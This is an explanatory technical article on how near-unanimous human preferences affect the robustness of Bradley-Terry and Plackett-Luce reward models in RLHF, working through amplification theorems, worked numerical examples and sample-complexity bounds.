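# How the strength of human preferences affects the robustness of reward models trained for RLHF

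## What is a strong preference, and how does a reward model learn from it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or good tone, because people who can't define a good answer can still pick the better of two. Developers use a large collection of these picks to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. People are almost evenly split on some pairs of answers and nearly unanimous on others. There is evidence that the near-unanimous picks can make the scores less reliable, since a model that fits them can become very sensitive to small changes. There is also evidence that they can make the scores more reliable, since they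 are often the clearest data available.

### From one comparison to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human comparisons and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

In a typical comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other is a sentence listing sharks, whales and dolphins. The preferred response is the first, which names two species, as the prompt asked.

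The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer on top. That layer reads the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and turns it into one number. The network scores each response separately, so something has to connect two scores to one pick. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the score gap, the first response's score minus the second's, and p is the probability that people choose the first response. Equal scores give p = 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives p = 0.9. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change p, because the formula uses only the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists have long used the same formula, which they call binary logit, to model consumer choice.

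Training starts from whatever scores the network initially produces and corrects them pair by pair. The loss for each pair is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.11 when the preferred response leads by 2.2, and 2.3 when it trails by 2.2. Each training step pushes the score gap in the annotator's direction. The push is proportional to 1 − p, so it weakens as the model becomes more confident in the annotator's choice. Lambert reports that developers usually make a single pass through the data because more passes risk overfitting.

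Suppose ten annotators judge the ocean pair and nine choose "Dolphin and shark." The average loss is then 0.9 × (−log p) + 0.1 × (−log(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.9, where the gap is about 2.2. Beyond that point, widening the gap adds more loss from the one dissenting vote than it removes from the other nine. If all ten annotators agreed, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

Developers then use the reward model to train the language model, now called the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by a coefficient τ. In the ideal solution, the policy's probability for a response is proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(score/τ). With τ = 1, a score gap of 2.2 between two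 responses multiplies the starting odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by nine, and a gap of 4.6 multiplies them by 99. A reward model that ranks two responses correctly can therefore still skew the policy by exaggerating the gap between them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each response has an implicit score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, times a constant. The loss is again the Bradley-Terry loss. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that this loss uses the direction of each preference but ignores its strength.

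### Three quantities that go by the name of strength

Researchers use "preference strength" to mean at least three different things, and much of the apparent disagreement in this field is easier to follow once you distinguish them.

Stated strength is an annotator's own report of how much better one response is. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Diverging Preferences*, annotators mark their preferred response as "significantly" or "slightly" better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay for the improvement. In one pair with a high price, the preferred response fully answered a question about common data structures, while the rejected response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low price, both responses accurately defined the nuclear family.

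Choice probability is the share of choices that go to one response of a pair. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) note that in the econometrics of demand it means the proportion of a population that prefers one option, while psychologists more often mean how frequently a single person picks that option over repeated trials. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) use the population meaning and call a preference dominant when its probability is near 0 or 1. From here on, a strong preference means a dominant one.

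The score gap is a property of the trained network. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) calls this difference in reward "preference strength". In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) use the term for a similar quantity, the difference in underlying value that a good reward model should recover.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the choice probability p and the score gap d determine each other. The gap is d = log(p / (1 − p)), which statisticians call the log-odds.

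| Choice probability | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

As the preference probability approaches 1, raising it by the same amount requires a larger increase in the reward gap. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, or ten percentage points, requires the gap to grow by 0.41. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, less than one percentage point, requires an increase of 2.3, more than five times as much. Each additional nine adds about 2.3 more, so the gap has no upper limit. The same pattern holds near 0, where the gap becomes increasingly negative.

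The Bradley-Terry formula does not include how strongly people say they prefer a response. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the consequence with two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone makes the same choice within each pair, so both choice probabilities are near 1 and the model assigns both pairs a similar, very large reward gap. If asked how much better the chosen response was, the same people would presumably say "slightly" for the spelling pair and "much" for the medical pair.

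Policy training adds up scores across prompts, so the gaps between scores act as measures of importance, even though the reward model is meant only to predict choices, which it does here. A policy that cannot improve on every prompt will improve where the gaps are large. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm with access only to which response won can always find the model that its developer would most prefer, because this information is not enough to determine how to trade one prompt against another.

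Economists knew about this problem long before language models existed. He and Natenzon retell a story credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small extras such as a bell. The child still cannot choose between bicycle and pony, but immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the one without. The bell is only a minor improvement, but the child chooses the bicycle that has it with probability 1 because the two bicycles are so easy to compare.

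People pick the better option less reliably when the options are harder to compare, even if the difference in value is the same. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, also described by He and Natenzon, participants picked the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas, and each was chosen half the time against the other. A third, slightly larger rectangle was chosen 85% of the time against the one of similar shape and 67% against the one of different shape. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these results. The 50% result requires equal scores for the first two, so the third must lead both by the same amount, but 85% requires a lead of 1.7 and 67% a lead of 0.7. He and Natenzon study a wider family of models that divides the difference in value by a measure of how unlike the options are. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) found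 that difficulty also matters in choices among goods, lotteries and delayed payments. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their own earlier choice on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. Khorasani and colleagues make the corresponding point for language models. If judgements are noisier on some prompts than on others, choice probabilities show the gap in value only relative to the noise, and doubling both leaves every probability unchanged.

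Annotators can be evenly split even when each states a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, annotators chose opposite responses and each called their own choice significantly better. A reward model should give such pairs small score gaps. In their tests, however, Bradley-Terry reward models gave pairs with divided annotators gaps similar to those of pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every individual vote. The Bradley-Terry formula guarantees that the score gap matches the probability the model predicts, but whether that probability matches the real share of people who prefer a response has to be measured.

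### What reaches the training data

Many projects collect graded judgements of preference strength. Lambert cites a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that does not allow ties. Before training, however, projects commonly discard the grades and keep only which response the annotator chose and which they rejected. Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known exception. Its loss function included a term that encouraged a wider gap between the two responses' reward scores when the annotator stated a stronger preference. Meta dropped that term for Llama 3, and no method for using preference strength has become standard.

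The split of votes is usually lost too. When several people judge a pair, developers usually merge their labels by majority, so a 3–2 decision and a 5–0 decision are both recorded as one win. Often a pair gets only one judgement. Prompts also seldom recur. Khorasani and colleagues counted 6,766 usable training comparisons in HelpSteer2, spread over 6,765 different prompts.

A reward model trained on such data is given only one winner per pair, not the probability of that choice, so it has to infer from similar pairs how lopsided a larger vote would have been. If short answers beat long ones nine times in ten across thousands of prompts about simple facts, the network can learn a reward gap of about 2.2 for that kind of difference. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that standard RLHF relies entirely on this generalisation to learn strength. The result depends on what people prefer, who did the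 judging, the network's design, and which pairs resemble one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that pooled comparisons yield a single score whose odds summarise one particular way of sampling and combining many evaluators, rather than a neutral "human preference".

### Kinds of robustness

Whether strong preferences make a reward model fragile depends partly on what counts as fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli consider small changes in the data or the training run. Two models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds may predict 0.99 and 0.999 for the same pair. Both predictions count the same in a test of accuracy, but the gap between the two responses' scores is 2.3 larger in the second model, and other predictions that depend on those scores may also change. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 can cause a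 change many times larger in another pair's probability.

A good reward model should give similar scores to texts with the same meaning. If a prompt asks for species that "inhabit the sea", for example, "Shark and dolphin" should score about the same as "Dolphin and shark". Wu and colleagues tested this by altering a standard benchmark in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and stray quotation marks, and checking whether models still ranked the better response first. Leading reward models often failed, and swapping the format of the final answer in mathematics problems could cut a model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

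Wrong labels also cause trouble. Annotators work under time pressure, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A robust model would change little if a few labels flipped. But wrong labels are hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues traced over 75% of the disagreements between annotators to factors such as response length, response complexity or an ambiguous prompt, which are matters of taste or interpretation more than mistakes.

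A reward model also has to score pairs unlike any in its training data. Wu and colleagues note that preference datasets are small and contain accidental patterns, such as longer responses tending to win, and that a policy in training will exploit any of these patterns the reward model has learned. Information about preference strength might help with unfamiliar pairs, because it can imply preferences between responses that nobody compared. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, which implies that they prefer B to C.

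Making a reward model more robust to one kind of change can make it less accurate on other inputs. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.6% on altered chat prompts but fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on the original ones.

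## Why can a small change in a strong preference overturn another prediction?

Suppose a prompt asks for two animals that live in the ocean, and a developer collects three responses. A is "Dolphin and shark", B is "Shark and whale", and C is a spreadsheet error. Annotators compare A with C and B with C, but nobody compares A with B. The reward model still scores all three responses, and the scores of A and B imply how often people would choose A over B. If 99% of people chose A over C and 98% chose B over C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 67% would choose A over B. If 98% had chosen A over C instead, it would predict an even split, so a one-point change in a strong preference moves the prediction about A and B by 17 points.

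This is the effect behind the theory of Xu and Kankanhalli, who proved that the amplification has no upper limit as preferences get stronger.

### One prediction as a function of two others

The theory covers any preference model that uses a curve, g, to turn the difference between two scores into a choice probability. Xu and Kankanhalli assume that the probability depends only on this difference. They also assume that the curve always rises, approaches 0 for very negative differences and 1 for very positive ones, and has a slope that changes continuously. The curve must also be symmetric, so that the probability of choosing A over B and the probability of choosing B over A sum to 1. The logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model meets these assumptions, as does the cumulative normal curve that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used for comparisons in 1927.

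Whatever score C has, the gap between A and B equals the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B. Each probability corresponds to exactly one gap, so two of the probabilities determine the remaining one. Let x be the probability that people choose A over C, y the probability that they choose C over B, and z the probability that they choose A over B. Then

z = g(g⁻¹(x) + g⁻¹(y))

where g⁻¹ turns a probability back into a score gap. In the Bradley-Terry model the gap is the log-odds, so adding gaps means multiplying odds:

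z = 1 / (1 + (1 − x)(1 − y) / (xy))

In the ocean example, x is 0.99 and y is 0.02, since 98% choose B over C. The odds are 99 to 1 for A over C and 1 to 49 for C over B. Their product is about 2.02 to 1, which gives z = 0.67.

People's actual choices need not follow this rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that choice probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when each response can be given a number so that the odds of choosing one response over another equal the first's number divided by the second's. Whitfill and Slocum report evidence from their annotators that real preferences don't have this form. A fitted Bradley-Terry model follows the rule anyway, because all its predictions come from one set of scores.

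Pukdee and colleagues also showed that the training loss weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so a pair that nobody compared has no weight. If nobody compared A with B, training can correct a bad prediction for that pair only through what the network carries over from similar pairs.

### How large the amplification gets

Xu and Kankanhalli measure sensitivity as the rate at which z changes with x when y is held fixed. They call z "M-sensitive" to x wherever the absolute value of that rate exceeds M, and they focus on M > 1, where the prediction z changes faster than x.

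By the chain rule, the A–B probability changes with the A–C probability at a rate equal to the curve's slope at the A–B gap divided by its slope at the A–C gap. The curve is almost flat near a probability of 1, so a small rise in the A–C probability corresponds to a large increase in the A–C gap. If A and B have similar scores, the same increase in the A–B gap falls on the steep middle of the curve and changes the A–B probability substantially.

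For the Bradley-Terry model the rate is

y(1 − y) / (x + y − 2xy − 1)²

The slope of the logistic curve at probability p is p(1 − p), so the rate simplifies to z(1 − z) / (x(1 − x)), a form that isn't in the paper. The numerator is largest when z is 0.5, where it equals 1/4, so the rate is at most 1/(4x(1 − x)). The table gives this worst-case limit and the corresponding one for the normal curve, both newly calculated from the formulas.

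| Probability of choosing A over C | Largest amplification, Bradley-Terry | Largest amplification, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.999 | 250 | 118 |

A strong preference does not always have this effect. The shorter form shows that the rate exceeds 1 only when the inferred pair is closer to an even split than the pair that changed. If A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 99% of the time, the model predicts that A beats B 99.99% of the time. The rate is then only about 0.01, so errors shrink in the prediction. If people are instead evenly split between C and B, z equals x and the rate is exactly 1.

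The problem arises when A and B each beat C overwhelmingly, or each lose to it overwhelmingly, and the model has to infer whether A or B is better by subtracting one large gap from another. Ranking two chess masters by their results against a beginner is similar, because both win nearly every game and so the ranking depends on a few odd losses.

Xu and Kankanhalli map where this happens by treating x and y as the sides of a unit square. For a given M above 1, the M-sensitive area has two parts. In one, y is below 1/(1 + M) and x is above the threshold

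1 − (√((1/y − 1)/M) − 1) / (1/y − 2)

The other part is its mirror image, with y near 1 and x near 0. With y at 0.02, the threshold works out at 0.918 for M = 2, 0.975 for M = 10 and 0.988 for M = 20. The total area of the two parts is

½ ln((M − 1)/(M + 1)) + (1/(2√M)) ln((√M + 1)/(√M − 1))

This area is about 7.4% of the square at M = 2, 1.2% at M = 5 and 0.32% at M = 10. It approaches 35% as M falls towards 1, so roughly a third of the square has some amplification. For large M, the area shrinks in proportion to 1/M².

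Real choice probabilities don't spread evenly over the square, so these percentages are not the chance that a real pair falls in the sensitive area. Xu and Kankanhalli point out that the distribution of choice probabilities depends on how widely the scores are spread. If scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 or less, the most common choice probability between two random responses is 0.5. If the variance is above 1, the distribution of these probabilities has two peaks, which move towards 0 and 1 as the variance grows. A reward model with widely spread scores will therefore make many near-certain predictions, but amplification also requires two responses whose scores are close to each other and far from the score of the response that links them.

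### The worked example, recomputed

The paper's own example uses the same starting numbers, 0.99 for A over C and 0.02 for C over B. Two models trained on this data differ slightly, perhaps because of randomness in the optimisation or different training settings. One learns 0.9801 for A over C and the other learns 0.9999, each 1% away from 0.99. Both learn 0.02 for C over B.

Xu and Kankanhalli report that the models' predictions for A over B are about 0.50 and 0.96. The 0.50 is right, but the 0.96 should be 0.995, because odds of 9,999 to 1 multiplied by 1 to 49 give 204 to 1. The paper later gives 0.95 for the same inputs, while their conference poster gives 0.5013 and 0.9951, which match the formula. The error understates the effect they describe. The normal curve gives 0.50 and 0.95 for the two models, so the example doesn't depend on the logistic curve.

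The rate rises over this range, from about 13 at 0.9801 to 22 at 0.99 and 49 at 0.9999. As a result, z falls by 0.17 at the lower end of the range and rises by 0.33 at the upper end, whereas using the rate at 0.99 alone would give a change of 0.22 in either direction.

The two deviations are the same size in percentage terms, but they are very different errors. Going from 0.99 to 0.9801 doubles the share of dissenters from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 and narrows the score gap from 4.6 to 3.9. Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces the dissenters to 1 in 10,000 and doubles the gap to 9.2. The second change is hard to call minor, except in the sense that few datasets could detect it, which is a matter of sampling error. The change to 0.9801 supports the theory better because an ordinary-looking error wipes out a two-to-one lead in another prediction.

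Neither model ranks B above A. The order would reverse if the probability of choosing A over C fell below 0.98, which is the probability of choosing B over C. At 0.97, the model would predict that 60% of people choose B over A.

### The general theorem and two gaps in its proof

Theorem 1 extends the Bradley-Terry result to every curve that meets the five assumptions. For any M, there is a value of y and a threshold below 1 such that z is M-sensitive to x whenever x is above the threshold. The poster gives the corresponding result for x near 0.

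In the proof, Xu and Kankanhalli first argue (Lemma 2) that the slope of the curve tends to zero for very large gaps, so dividing by that slope can give a number as large as they need. They then choose y so that the gap between A and B stays at a fixed, moderate value, where the slope is not close to zero. The ratio of the slopes then exceeds M.

Lemma 2 doesn't quite follow from the assumptions. According to the proof, if the slope kept returning to some positive value, the curve would eventually climb past 1. That is true if every steep stretch has at least some minimum width, but a curve whose steep stretches keep getting narrower can meet all five assumptions without its slope settling at zero. The lemma holds with an extra condition, for example that the slope always decreases past some point.

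The logistic and normal curves both meet this condition. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) compares the two and finds that both have vanishing gradients at large gaps. The paper treats this flatness as a training problem, because a near-certain preference requires a very large gap, but the gradient that should produce it shrinks as the gap grows. It proposes using an exponential function instead, which rises without limit and so falls outside Theorem 1.

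The other gap is that the theorem requires a single value of y to work for every x above the threshold, but in the proof, y depends on x. The theorem is still true for Bradley-Terry. With y fixed, the rate approaches (1 − y)/y as x approaches 1, so any y below 1/(1 + M) works. For y = 0.02, the limit is 49. It fails for a curve with heavier tails, such as the cumulative Cauchy distribution, which meets all five assumptions but has a rate that approaches 1 when y is fixed. For the Cauchy curve, the proof supports only the weaker claim that for every x close enough to 1, some y makes z M-sensitive. Neither gap affects standard reward models, which use the logistic curve.

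### Does the amplification depend on the units?

The log-odds of A over B are the sum of the log-odds of A over C and those of C over B. If the log-odds of A over C fall by 0.7 and those of C over B stay the same, the log-odds of A over B also fall by 0.7, however strong the preferences are. The amplification appears only when we measure changes in probability, which raises the question of when probability is the right measure.

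Some kinds of error in the data affect strong preferences more than even ones. If annotators click the wrong button on 1% of votes at random, a true share of 99% becomes 98.02%, almost exactly the paper's 0.9801, and its log-odds fall by 0.69. An evenly split pair stays at 50%, so its log-odds don't change.

But the annotators would presumably also misclick when they compared B with C. The probability of choosing C over B would then rise from 0.02 to 0.0296, and the prediction for A over B would fall from 0.67 to 0.60, not to 0.50. Errors that affect both comparisons partly cancel, so the full drop in the paper's example requires an error that affects only one of them.

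By contrast, differences between training runs change the scores directly. If a new random seed changes only C's score, the predictions for A over C and C over B change, but the prediction for A over B doesn't. If the seed instead lowers A's score by 0.7, the prediction for A over B changes by the same amount whether or not anyone strongly preferred A to C. On this view, the strong preference hides the noise rather than amplifying it, because two models can give almost identical predictions for the easy comparison with C and still give different predictions for A over B.

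Adding a comparison to the training data can also move the scores in more than one way. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a broad class of methods including Bradley-Terry training and DPO, adding a comparison with a small weight never lowers the winning response's score relative to the losing response's, under mild conditions. They found no such general guarantee for the individual scores. When they ran DPO on six Llama models, the preferred response's score sometimes fell after a training step and the rejected response's score sometimes rose. An extra vote for A over C might therefore raise A's score, lower C's, or move both in the same direction by different amounts. Only some of these changes affect the prediction for A against B, whereas the theory holds one probability fixed and changes another.

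The training loss still provides a good argument for taking the amplification seriously. Pukdee and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the compared pairs. KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Here it is the extra loss from a wrong prediction.

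If the true values are 0.99 for A over C and 0.67 for A over B, a model that predicts 0.9801 for A over C has an extra loss of about 0.003 on that pair. Its prediction of 0.50 for A over B would have an extra loss of about 0.057, 19 times as much, if the data included that pair. For the model that predicts 0.9999 for A over C, the two losses are 0.036 and 1.13, a ratio of 31. For very small errors, the ratio equals the sensitivity defined by Xu and Kankanhalli, which is 22 here. These figures are a new calculation that combines the two papers. Training can therefore stop very close to the best possible loss on the comparisons in the data and still be much further from it on the missing comparison. Switching to log-odds does not remove this problem.

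The effect also depends on how the prediction is used. A developer who takes the highest-scoring response would get A from both models in the example. But if A and B start out equally likely and τ is 1, a policy trained on the scores would choose A over B about half the time under one reward model and 99.5% of the time under the other.

### Are rankings of three or more responses safer?

Annotators can rank several responses instead of picking the better of two. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its weight, e^score, divided by the total weight of the responses still available. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 100, 99 and 1. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 100/200 times 99/100, or 0.495.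 With only two responses, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Xu and Kankanhalli express the probability of one ranking in terms of the probabilities of others. They use pairs of rankings that differ only in the order of the last two responses, such as C, A, B and C, B, A, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the score gap between those two. They then calculate the area in which the original ranking's probability is M-sensitive to one of these others. They get

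β² / (6αM²)

where α is a number above 1 and β a number between 0 and 1, both of which depend on the remaining score gaps. Theorem 2 states that this area is smaller than the Bradley-Terry area for every M above 1. They conclude that models of rankings are more robust than models of pairs. Adding responses raises α and lowers β, so they expect longer rankings to be more robust still, though more expensive to collect.

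The paper's appendix ends the same calculation with M instead of M², but redoing the integral gives M². With M, Theorem 2 would be false. At M = 10, with α and β close to 1, the area for rankings would be 1.7% of the square, about five times the Bradley-Terry figure.

Even with the right formula, the two areas measure different things. The Bradley-Terry area describes how one pairwise prediction depends on another, while the Plackett-Luce area describes how the probability of one whole ranking depends on that of another. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, so each ranking's probability and its changes tend to be small.

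Using Plackett-Luce instead of Bradley-Terry doesn't change the answer to the question that opened this section. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability that A ranks above B is A's weight divided by the combined weight of A and B, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for the same scores. The formula for inferring A against B from their comparisons with C therefore stays the same, as do all the amplification figures in the table above.

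The comparison of areas has two problems. First, the probabilities of two different rankings of the same responses can't sum to more than 1, so the possible combinations fill only half of the unit square. At M = 2, the largest possible sensitive area for rankings is 4.2% of the square but 8.3% of the possible combinations, compared with 7.4% for Bradley-Terry. Second, the calculation holds α and β constant while the two ranking probabilities vary, but with three responses those probabilities determine every score gap, and therefore α and β.

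One can also compare the two models at a single set of scores instead of by area. Weights of 100, 99 and 1 give α = 1.01 and β = 0.99, the values Xu and Kankanhalli use to illustrate their result. By their formula, the probability of the ranking A, B, C changes 97.5 times as fast as that of the ranking C, A, B. In the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, the prediction for A over B changes 25.5 times as fast as the prediction for A over C, so the ranking model is more sensitive at these scores.

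There are better reasons to collect rankings. An annotator who ranks A, B and C has to decide between A and B, so the model no longer depends on C to tell them apart, although a direct vote on A against B would do the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also reports that when annotators have different tastes, pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

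### The proposed trade-off

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers can either model strong preferences faithfully and accept less robustness, or weaken them to gain robustness. They suggest that faithful modelling may suit a model used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain. Weakening strong preferences may suit a general-purpose model, which will be used on many comparisons that its training data didn't cover.

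Weakening strong preferences can throw away information. If a developer caps every choice probability at 0.9, the largest possible amplification drops from 25 to 2.8. But A and B now both beat C with probability 0.9, so the model predicts an even split between them instead of favoring A two to one. Halving all the score gaps is gentler because it preserves the order of the three. The predictions become 0.91 for A over C, 0.875 for B over C and 0.59 for A over B, and the amplification in this example falls from 22 to 2.9.

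That improvement may not carry over to the policy, however. The ideal policy depends only on the ratio of score to τ, so a developer who halves every score and also halves τ gets the same policy as before, even though the reward model's predictions have become much less sensitive. Weakening strong preferences helps the policy only if τ stays the same or if the large score gaps shrink by more than the small ones.

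The trade-off also depends on A and B never being compared directly. A developer who can pay for more labels could use them to compare close pairs like this one, which would give the model direct evidence without changing the strong preferences. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that determine how efficiently a model learns from comparisons, one of which is connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. Comparing every pair is impossible at scale because each new prompt brings its own responses, but a few well-chosen comparisons could remove some of the most fragile inferences.

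Xu and Kankanhalli list several limits of their analysis. Language models are trained with preference models but are not preference models themselves, so they may show similar sensitivities without matching the formulas exactly. The analysis assumes a finite set of options, which they consider a minor restriction in practice. It also doesn't apply to cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that these cycles can arise when a different quality decides each comparison. No set of scores can represent them, because the score gaps around any cycle must sum to zero.

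Predicting a preference between two options from how each compares with a third can also fail even when the data contain no circular or strong preferences. If the child in Savage's story is evenly split between the pony and each bicycle, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split between the two bicycles, with a sensitivity of 1, but the child would certainly choose the one with the bell.

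## How much can a reward model learn from unanimous labels?

In the ocean example, the prediction for A over B depends on whether 98.01%, 99% or 99.99% of people choose A over the spreadsheet error C. Those shares are hard to tell apart by counting votes. If the true share is 99% and 100 people vote, there is a 37% chance that nobody picks C, a 37% chance that one person does and an 18% chance that two do. The best-fitting score gap between A and C is infinite with no votes for C, 4.6 with one and 3.9 with two.

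### What each vote reveals

A few votes on a lopsided pair are enough to show which response people prefer, but estimating how strongly they prefer it takes far more. Five votes in a row for A would happen only 3% of the time if people were evenly split, but 95% of the time if each vote had a 99% chance of going to A.

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely data can determine an unknown number. In the Bradley-Terry model, it comes from the same push that drives training. A vote for the favoured response pushes the estimated gap up in proportion to 1 − p, and a vote against it pushes the gap down in proportion to p. At the true gap these pushes average zero, and their variance is

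p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

That variance is the Fisher information of one vote. With n independent votes, the standard error of the estimated gap (the typical size of its error) is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

A vote carries the most information about the reward gap, 0.25, when people are evenly split. At p = 0.99 it carries 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much, because 99 votes in 100 only confirm what the model already predicts. With 100 votes, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 at p = 0.6, where the true gap is 0.41, and about 1.0 at p = 0.99, where the true gap is 4.6. Reducing the error at p = 0.99 to 0.2 would take about 2,500 votes.

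The formula fails if all 100 annotators agree, because the estimated p is then 1 and the estimated information is zero. The votes still support a gap above about 3.5, because a choice probability below 0.97 would produce 100 matching votes less than 5% of the time. They don't set an upper limit, because unanimous votes become more likely as the gap grows.

### Does sampling error make the amplification worse?

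The amplification described in the previous section can reach 1/(4p(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 1. But the sampling error in p itself is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as p approaches 1. Multiplying the two gives the worst-case standard error in the inferred preference between A and B:

1 / (4√(n p(1 − p)))

| Probability of choosing A over C | Standard error of that probability, 100 votes | Largest amplification | Worst-case error in the inferred preference |
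|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.049 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 25 | 0.25 |

Between 0.6 and 0.99, the amplification grows 24-fold, but the error in the inferred preference grows only about fivefold, so the amplification figures alone overstate how fast the problem grows.

These errors hold only if the model's estimate of the preference between B and C is exact. If that estimate also comes from 100 votes at a preference of 0.99, the worst-case error rises to about 0.35 by the formula, or about 0.30 after accounting for the curvature of the logistic function. 100 direct votes between two equally good responses A and B give a standard error of 0.05. Matching that precision by comparing A and B each with C would take about 5,000 votes per pair, or 100 times as many votes in total.

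### Guarantees that grow exponentially

The same loss of information appears in theorems about how many comparisons RLHF needs. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. The main term in their bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to 1/(S√n), where

S = 1 / (2 + e^(−2F) + e^(2F))

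and F is the largest allowed size of the weights. The widest gap that such weights can produce is 2F, and S equals p(1 − p) at that gap. The factor 1/S is about 10 for a widest gap of 2, 101 for a gap of 4.6 and 9,900 for a gap of 9.2. Nika and colleagues also assume that every score lies between 0 and 1, which keeps p(1 − p) above 0.19, so the factor is pessimistic for their own setting. It matters more where scores can spread further.

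Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential growth to one step in the standard proofs. To convert an error in a choice probability p into an error in a score, the proofs divide by p(1 − p), using its value at the widest score gap as the worst case. This ignores the drop in sampling error as p approaches 1. For a single pair, including that drop reduces the factor at p = 0.99 from 101 to 10, and the growth remains exponential but with half the exponent.

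Chen and colleagues argue that the problem comes partly from which responses the algorithms compare. If one response comes from the improving policy and the other from the weak starting model, the policy wins nearly every time and the votes give little information about how to improve it further. Their algorithm instead draws the second response from a recent version of the policy, and updates that version in stages. They proved the first bound on the number of comparisons that grows polynomially with the score range, although the proof assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features. The bound grows with the seventh power of the range. Ignoring all other factors, the seventh power is smaller than an exponential only for ranges above about 21, so the practical case for the method depends more on experiments.

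In one of those experiments, they ran three rounds of DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When both responses in a pair came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second round to −0.02 after the third. When one came from the starting model, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The paper's table swaps the two final rewards, judging by its text and main results.) The win rates against the starting model were much closer, at 91% and 89%, so models with similarly high win rates can still differ greatly in quality.

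### Why the best-fitting scores can be infinite

When all the labels for a pair of responses agree, no finite gap between their scores fits those labels best. Comparisons with other responses can make the best-fitting gap finite. As Butler and Whelan explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2000), L. R. Ford found the exact condition in 1957. All the responses have finite best-fitting scores unless they can be split into two groups, with one group winning every comparison against the other.

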